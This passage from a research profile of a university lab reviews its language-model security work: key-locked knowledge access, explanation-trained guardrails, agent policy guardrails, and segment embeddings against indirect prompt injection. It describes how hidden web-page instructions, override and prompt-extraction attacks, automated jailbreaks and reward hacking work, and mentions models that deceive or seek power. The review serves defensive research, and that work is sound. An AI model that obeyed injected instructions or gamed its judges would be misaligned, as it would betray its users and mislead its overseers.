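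The F1 scores for the invented authors, between 97.1 and 99.0, are weaker than they look. F1 here penalizes both wrongly given answers and wrongly refused ones, but most of the questions were public, so a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 95.2. The reported precision and recall imply that, without the key, Llama 2 7B answered about 69 of 400 restricted questions, Llama 3 8B about 43, and Llama 2 13B about five.

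Liu and colleagues also tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every restricted question. This is hard to reconcile with the leaks just described, because a wrong key should not protect the data better than no key. They conclude that only an exact match works, but they tested random strings rather than near copies of the right key, and near copies had sometimes worked on the lab's fingerprinted models. Guessing keys also doesn't test whether a jailbreak could get the restricted answer without a key.

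If the key leaks, whoever has it can unlock everything it protects. All authorised users share one fixed key, so the publisher cannot withdraw a single person's access, and changing the key would presumably require more training. Liu and co-authors call for strict key management but leave it to the publisher. A conventional login with a filter on the model's answers would be easier to update, but they argue that the filter would block too much, because a model that doesn't take permissions into account mixes public and restricted knowledge in the same answer. That is plausible, but their experiments did not include a filter for comparison.

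### Guardrails that explain themselves

Guardrails are easier to replace than the models they protect, but they can also learn shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, including Qin Liu and Chen, 2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal states. The detectors were over 98% accurate on familiar data but recognised at most 43% of harmful requests from two unfamiliar collections, because they had learned typical phrasing and alarming words.

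In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail on explanations to try to teach it more than surface patterns. They started with conversations that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Two larger models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, received each conversation with its correct label and wrote a critique explaining the label. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guardrail from Meta, to produce both the label and the critique, using the sum of the two losses as the training loss.

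ThinkGuard gives its verdict before writing its critique, although the paper describes this as "slow thinking". The critique therefore cannot change the verdict on that conversation, and any benefit must come from what the model learned in training. A developer who needs only the verdict can save time by stopping the output there.

The table gives F1 on four public test sets.

| Guardrail | BeaverTails | Toxic Chat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardMix | Average |
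|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 64.5 | 43.4 | 77.2 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| Same model, trained on labels only | 83.7 | 56.0 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| ThinkGuard | 82.3 | 63.5 | 75.4 | 78.7 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 83.9 | 50.4 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 71.2 |

ThinkGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by 10.4 points on average. Ordinary training on the labels accounts for 7.9 of those points, and the critiques add the other 2.5. The critiques didn't improve results on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, and helped most on Toxic Chat and WildGuardMix, as one would expect if explanations help a model generalise.

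ThinkGuard's score on Toxic Chat fell from 63.5 to 49.8 when the lab tested it again for a later paper. Llama Guard 3 also scored lower in the later test, at 37.7, so a change in the test set-up may explain part of the drop.

*OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to images, video and audio. Some dangers appear only when inputs are combined. The words "I want to fly" and a photograph of someone on a rooftop are each harmless, but together they may suggest suicide. The researchers collected more than 210,000 examples, had large models write the critiques, and trained guardrail models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On text, the larger one averaged an F1 of 77.2, about the same as Qwen3-235B, a general model more than 30 times its size.

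Training with critiques raised F1 over training on labels alone by 1.5 points on text, 1.2 on images, 1.6 on video and 2.1 on audio. These gains are small but consistent, and support the more modest reading of ThinkGuard's results. On combinations of media, training with critiques improved on the untrained model in all three tests, while training on labels alone made the guardrail worse in two of them. But those tests appear to contain only unsafe examples, so they cannot show whether the guardrail also raises more false alarms.

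### Guardrails for agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that carry out tasks on websites and in other software. An agent can break a rule without producing anything harmful. Suppose a shopping agent must not buy alcohol or more than one cake, and must spend no more than $200. Each purchase may be acceptable alone, but together they may exceed $200, and a filter for dangerous content would not detect this.

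*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of about 60,000 pairs, each matching a record of a web agent's actions with a rule it may have broken. The pairs draw on 733 records and 2,195 rules. GPT-4o drafted the rules, and another model supplied most of the labels. People who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with the benchmark 89.8% of the time, so small differences between high-scoring models mean little.

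Llama Guard 3 and 4 often classified clear violations as safe. Large general models were more than 88% accurate but took 200 to 360 milliseconds per case, while models of 3 to 8 billion parameters without task-specific training were 61% to 69% accurate. The lab trained PolicyGuard-4B on the benchmark to be as accurate as the large models and as fast as the small ones, and the paper reports that it outperformed strong open and commercial models. The benchmark also tests whether a guardrail can detect violations from an agent's first one to five steps, which matters because some actions cannot be undone.

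Work outside the lab supports the case for specialised guardrails. *StepGuard* (2026) found that guardrails designed to catch harmful content generally performed poorly on agents, and that training on complete records of an agent's actions did not reliably help a guardrail judge single steps. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), by Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon, found that putting the rules in an agent's prompt did not reliably prevent violations. Compared with the prompt alone, a separate trained guardrail cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and blocked fewer legitimate actions.

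By May 2026 the lab was asking whether one guardrail could cover all these dangers. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 examples in 15 categories of harm. People settled only the 12,327 examples on which three language models disagreed, though the paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated. Their alternative to a single guardrail is RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five small specialist guardrails for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The system reports every violation the chosen specialists find. If the router detects no danger, it labels the conversation safe without running the specialists.

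RouteGuard's F1 for naming the right categories was 72.2 on data like that used in training, barely above the best single guardrail's 71.8. The difference was larger on two datasets held out from training, where RouteGuard scored 53.0 and the best single guardrail 46.4. All the systems did much worse on the held-out data.

Specialisation helped most with agents. A small agent-safety specialist scored 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a single guardrail of the same size, but the specialist in non-violent misconduct did slightly worse than the single guardrail. Mo and colleagues also found that RouteGuard lost less performance on old dangers when they added a specialist for a new one than a single model did when it learned the new danger. This comparison gave RouteGuard an advantage, because the researchers retrained its router on a fifth of the data from every category but trained the single models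 on each new category in turn.

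## Where the students went and what they work on now

Five of the eight students now do research at large technology companies. Two, Qin Liu and Mo, are still doctoral students under Chen, and the eighth, Tong, was due to finish an undergraduate degree in June 2026.

| Person | Time in the lab | Main security papers with the lab | Latest known post | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxuan Zhou | By 2021 to May 2023 | Offset Unlearning, ThinkGuard | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | December 2025 |
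| Fei Wang | By 2021 to October 2024 (defence) | DPoE, SudoLM, BadJudge | Research scientist, Google Research | Mid-2025 |
| Nan Xu | By 2022 to June 2025 (defence) | Cognitive Overload | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Mid-2025 |
| James Y. Huang | By 2022 to mid-2025 or later | Offset Unlearning | Senior applied scientist, Microsoft | Undated |
| Jiashu Xu | From 2021, as an undergraduate | Instructions as Backdoors, Instructional Fingerprinting | Research scientist, NVIDIA | Mid-2025 |
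| Qin Liu | Since 2022 | DPoE, Nested PoE, SudoLM | Doctoral candidate, UC Davis | April 2026 |
| Wenjie (Jacky) Mo | Since 2023 | Defensive demonstrations, RedCoder, RouteGuard | Doctoral student, UC Davis | June 2025 |
| Terry Tong | From 2024, as an undergraduate | Distributed backdoor triggers, BadJudge | Undergraduate, UC Davis | Early 2025 |

In his 2025 research statement, Chen says three graduates are at Google DeepMind. The LUKA Lab roster lists only Zhou and Nan Xu there. It lists Wang at Google Research, a separate part of the company, so Chen may be counting Wang as the third. According to The Org, a business directory, Wang started the job at Google in July 2025, after a year there as an intern.

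In January 2025 Chen told the Cognitive Computation Group that some students close to graduating were looking for faculty positions, or soon would be. Wang, Nan Xu and Huang went to companies instead. Jiashu Xu took a master's degree at Harvard before joining NVIDIA. Tong's own CV, *Terry's CV*, gives the end date of Tong's degree but lists no next post.

### Instructional Segment Embedding

Zhou's doctoral papers with Chen were about robustness, and he turned to security only after leaving USC. His main security paper from outside the lab is *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), later published at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhou is the last author and one of the two contact authors. The paper lists his employer as Zoom, the video-conferencing company, not Google DeepMind. The first author, Tong Wu of Princeton, also did the work at Zoom.

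The paper concerns whose instructions a language model should follow. A chatbot may receive system instructions from its developer, a request from a user and data from a third party, such as a web page. The developer's instructions should take priority over the user's, and the model should not follow any instructions in the web page. But the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If someone hides an instruction in the page and a user asks the model to summarise the page, the model may follow the hidden instruction instead. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

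Chat models usually mark the boundaries between these kinds of text with special tokens. Wu and colleagues see two weaknesses in that. Only a few tokens carry the information, so its influence may fade over a long document, and an attacker who learns the markers can imitate them. Their method labels every token instead. Each token *x* normally enters the model as an embedding of *D* numbers. The method adds a second list of numbers that depends only on where the token came from:

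input for token m = E_token[xₘ] + E_segment[hₘ]

Here *h* is 0 for system instructions, 1 for user text, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. So the word "delete" enters the network as different numbers in a user's request than in a web page. The surrounding software assigns these labels, so an attacker cannot change them by writing different text. BERT used a similar method to tell two sentences apart.

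Embeddings in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 numbers each, so four labels add only 16,384 parameters to a model with 8 billion. The labels have no meaning at first, and the model learns to use them through fine-tuning on examples that clearly separate instructions, data and replies.

In the first set of tests, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B and attacked it with text meant to make it output the word "hacked". They compared a training set of only ordinary examples with one that also contained injected instructions, which the model learned to ignore. The table gives the average success rate over four attacks, then the rate for the most successful one.

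| Training data | Position of injected text | Special tokens | Segment embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | End of the data | 49.4% / 92.8% | 33.7% / 59.6% |
| Ordinary | Beginning and end | 49.3% / 87.0% | 38.9% / 65.9% |
| With attacks | End of the data | under 1% / 1.0% | under 1% / 1.0% |
| With attacks | Beginning and end | 17.1% / 32.2% | 9.7% / 23.6% |

Training on attacks helped far more than the new embedding did. The embedding was most useful as an addition to that training, when the injected text appeared in places the training examples had not covered. The embedding hardly affected the quality of ordinary answers.

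A second set of tests, on Llama 3 8B, added users who tried to override the system instructions, extract them or obtain harmful content. The embedding raised the share of attacks that the model resisted by up to 18.7 percentage points on average. In the extraction tests, the lowest leak rate overstates that model's resistance, because the model was also the worst at following instructions and sometimes repeated only part of the secret text when an attack succeeded. With the embedding, one of three models answered about 10% more harmless requests, while the other two answered slightly fewer.

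Wu and colleagues tested the method only on single exchanges and on models of up to 13 billion parameters. They also concede that it offers limited protection against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. This is a serious limit because real attackers can keep trying.

Segment embedding is similar to SudoLM, although the two papers come from different groups. It gives text authority according to where the text came from, while SudoLM grants access according to who is asking. Both methods rely on a trained network to follow these rules, which it sometimes fails to do, whereas an operating system enforces such rules with fixed code.

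### Who still works on security

Security has been a small part of Zhou's published work since he left. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists six papers from 2024 and 2025 under his Zoom and Google DeepMind affiliations, and only one, *Instructional Segment Embedding*, is about security. Three are about preference optimization, which trains a model on choices between better and worse replies. The list omits some of his work with Chen's group, including ThinkGuard, so it understates his interest in security.

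Nan Xu says her work at Google DeepMind covers factual accuracy, models that handle images, and defenses against jailbreaks and other attacks. Her listed papers date from before she joined, so they don't show how much of her time now goes to security. It is also unclear how much Wang still works on security. He was still co-writing work on safeguards for image-and-text models in February 2025, but his internship at Google was about retrieving documents for models and using computing power better when they answer. Companies do not publish everything their researchers do, so a lack of security papers is weak evidence that someone has left the field.

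Besides security, Huang's interests include post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and methods that change a model's behaviour while it is running. Offset Unlearning, for example, corrects a large model's output without retraining it. Huang applies both to robustness and alignment, and has also worked with Chen on having several models cooperate so that a language model can handle new kinds of input.

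Jiashu Xu has moved furthest from the lab's subject. His publications page lists several papers from 2025 on NVIDIA's Cosmos, a family of models for robots, self-driving cars and other machines that act in the physical world. Some Cosmos models generate video of how a scene might develop, so developers can train and test machines in simulation. Version 2.5 of the video generator was trained on 200 million clips. Another model, Cosmos-Reason1, answers questions about physical situations and suggests what a machine should do next. The papers credit the work to a large team, so it is unclear what Xu contributed.

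One of his other NVIDIA papers deals with reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well with an automatic judge while its videos get worse or less varied. This is closer to his old work because reward hacking resembles a shortcut: the model exploits a signal that only roughly tracks what people want. To counter this, the researchers keep the model close to a set of reference data while it learns from the score. They tested the method with more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations.

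Xu still lists AI safety among his interests, and he co-wrote security papers published in 2024 and 2025. Publication delays make this work look more recent than it is. Mo, Xu and their co-authors first released the paper on defensive demonstrations in 2023, but it came out at a conference in 2025.

Tong moved from security to data selection before finishing at UC Davis. By early 2025 Tong was working on influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. The two topics are closely related, because data poisoning also depends on a few examples having a large effect.

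The two students who stayed, Liu and Mo, have most clearly continued to work on security. Liu now works mainly on the safety of language models and of models that also take images, and had four papers accepted for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing. Mo interned in the summer of 2025 at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, where the planned work included testing how language models behave in situations that raise questions of legal liability. He also co-led a UC Davis team that Amazon chose to attack other teams' coding models in a competition.

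### Tutorials, workshops and collaborators

Chen has also tried to build a larger research community around language model security. On 16 June 2024 he and six others taught a half-day tutorial at NAACL, the ACL's North American conference. Wang was the only student among the instructors. *Combating Security and Privacy Issues in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme, which gave 35 minutes each to attacks during training, attacks on finished models, privacy and copyright. The syllabus included the defences DPoE and Nested PoE, but the instructors estimated that at least 60% of the material came from other researchers. The instructors expected about 300 people to attend.

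Some of the lab's later work takes up open problems listed in the tutorial. One was how a defence could explain its decisions, which ThinkGuard tried to solve the following year. Another was what to do about private information that a model has already learned, which Offset Unlearning addresses.

The ACL's special interest group on security, SIGSEC, launched with Leon Derczynski, of the IT University of Copenhagen and NVIDIA, as president and Chen as secretary, according to ACL SIGSEC's launch notice from autumn 2023. The group aimed to connect language researchers with the information-security community through regular talks, a mailing list and an annual workshop. Chen was one of three organisers of the first workshop, held in August 2025. It received 34 submissions and accepted 16, according to ACL SIGSEC's *The First Workshop on LLM Security* (2025). Liu, Mo and Wang served on the programme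 committee, but neither Chen nor any of the eight students wrote a paper in the proceedings.

Two of those papers are by outsiders working on problems that the lab had also studied. Jiacheng Cai and colleagues proposed identifying models by their under-trained tokens, which a model has hardly learned. This has the same purpose as Instructional Fingerprinting, though they present it as a new approach. Panuthep Tasawong and colleagues studied guardrails that rely too heavily on keywords, a form of the shortcut problem. Both papers are better evidence of shared interests than of other groups adopting the lab's methods.

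The lab also did much of its security research with Chaowei Xiao, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at NVIDIA, who was previously at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Xiao's earlier security research includes a paper at a leading security conference in 2021, when Chen's group was still working mainly on accidental errors. He co-authored Instructional Fingerprinting, the defensive demonstrations paper, Cognitive Overload and the lab's 2024 survey of backdoors.

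Xiao's part was probably largest in AutoDAN, a 2024 method for automatically generating jailbreaks that are hard to spot. Nan Xu and Chen are co-authors, but SaFo Lab's *People* page lists the first author, Xiaogeng Liu, as a doctoral student in Xiao's group. Xiao is the last author, the usual place for a supervisor. It makes more sense to count AutoDAN as a collaboration led by Xiao's group than as a product of Chen's lab. Chen's group has also published backdoor research without Xiao, who is not an author of Nested PoE, BadJudge or the paper on triggers spread across a conversation.

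### Chen and Liu on existential safety

Chen and Liu have both written about existential safety, which concerns AI risks that could threaten humanity's survival or future. Their statements appear on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, and express their own views, not the lab's.

On his Future of Life Institute page, Chen writes that the failures behind today's jailbreaks, data leaks and unsafe outputs could become much more dangerous as models grow more capable and act more independently. Small gaps could then cause large harms in places such as hospitals or critical infrastructure. He wants systems to remain "controllable, auditable, and resilient", and offers ThinkGuard, OmniGuard and PolicyGuard as examples of his work towards that. He also mentions automated attacks in the style of AutoDAN as a way to find dangerous behaviour before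 the public encounters it.

Liu focuses more on models that pursue the wrong goals. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Liu describes "a real possibility" that misaligned or uncontrollable systems could do irreversible harm, and says that today's models already pursue unintended goals and misuse tools. Liu presents SudoLM as one response because its keys could restrict a model's access to tools and abilities as well as knowledge, which could reduce the risks of deception and power-seeking.

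SudoLM's published experiments did not include a model that was trying to deceive its operators, and such a model might not respect a permission system that it had only learned to follow. Chen's argument requires less new evidence because jailbreaks and leaks already happen, but it still depends on a prediction that their consequences will grow faster than the defences improve.
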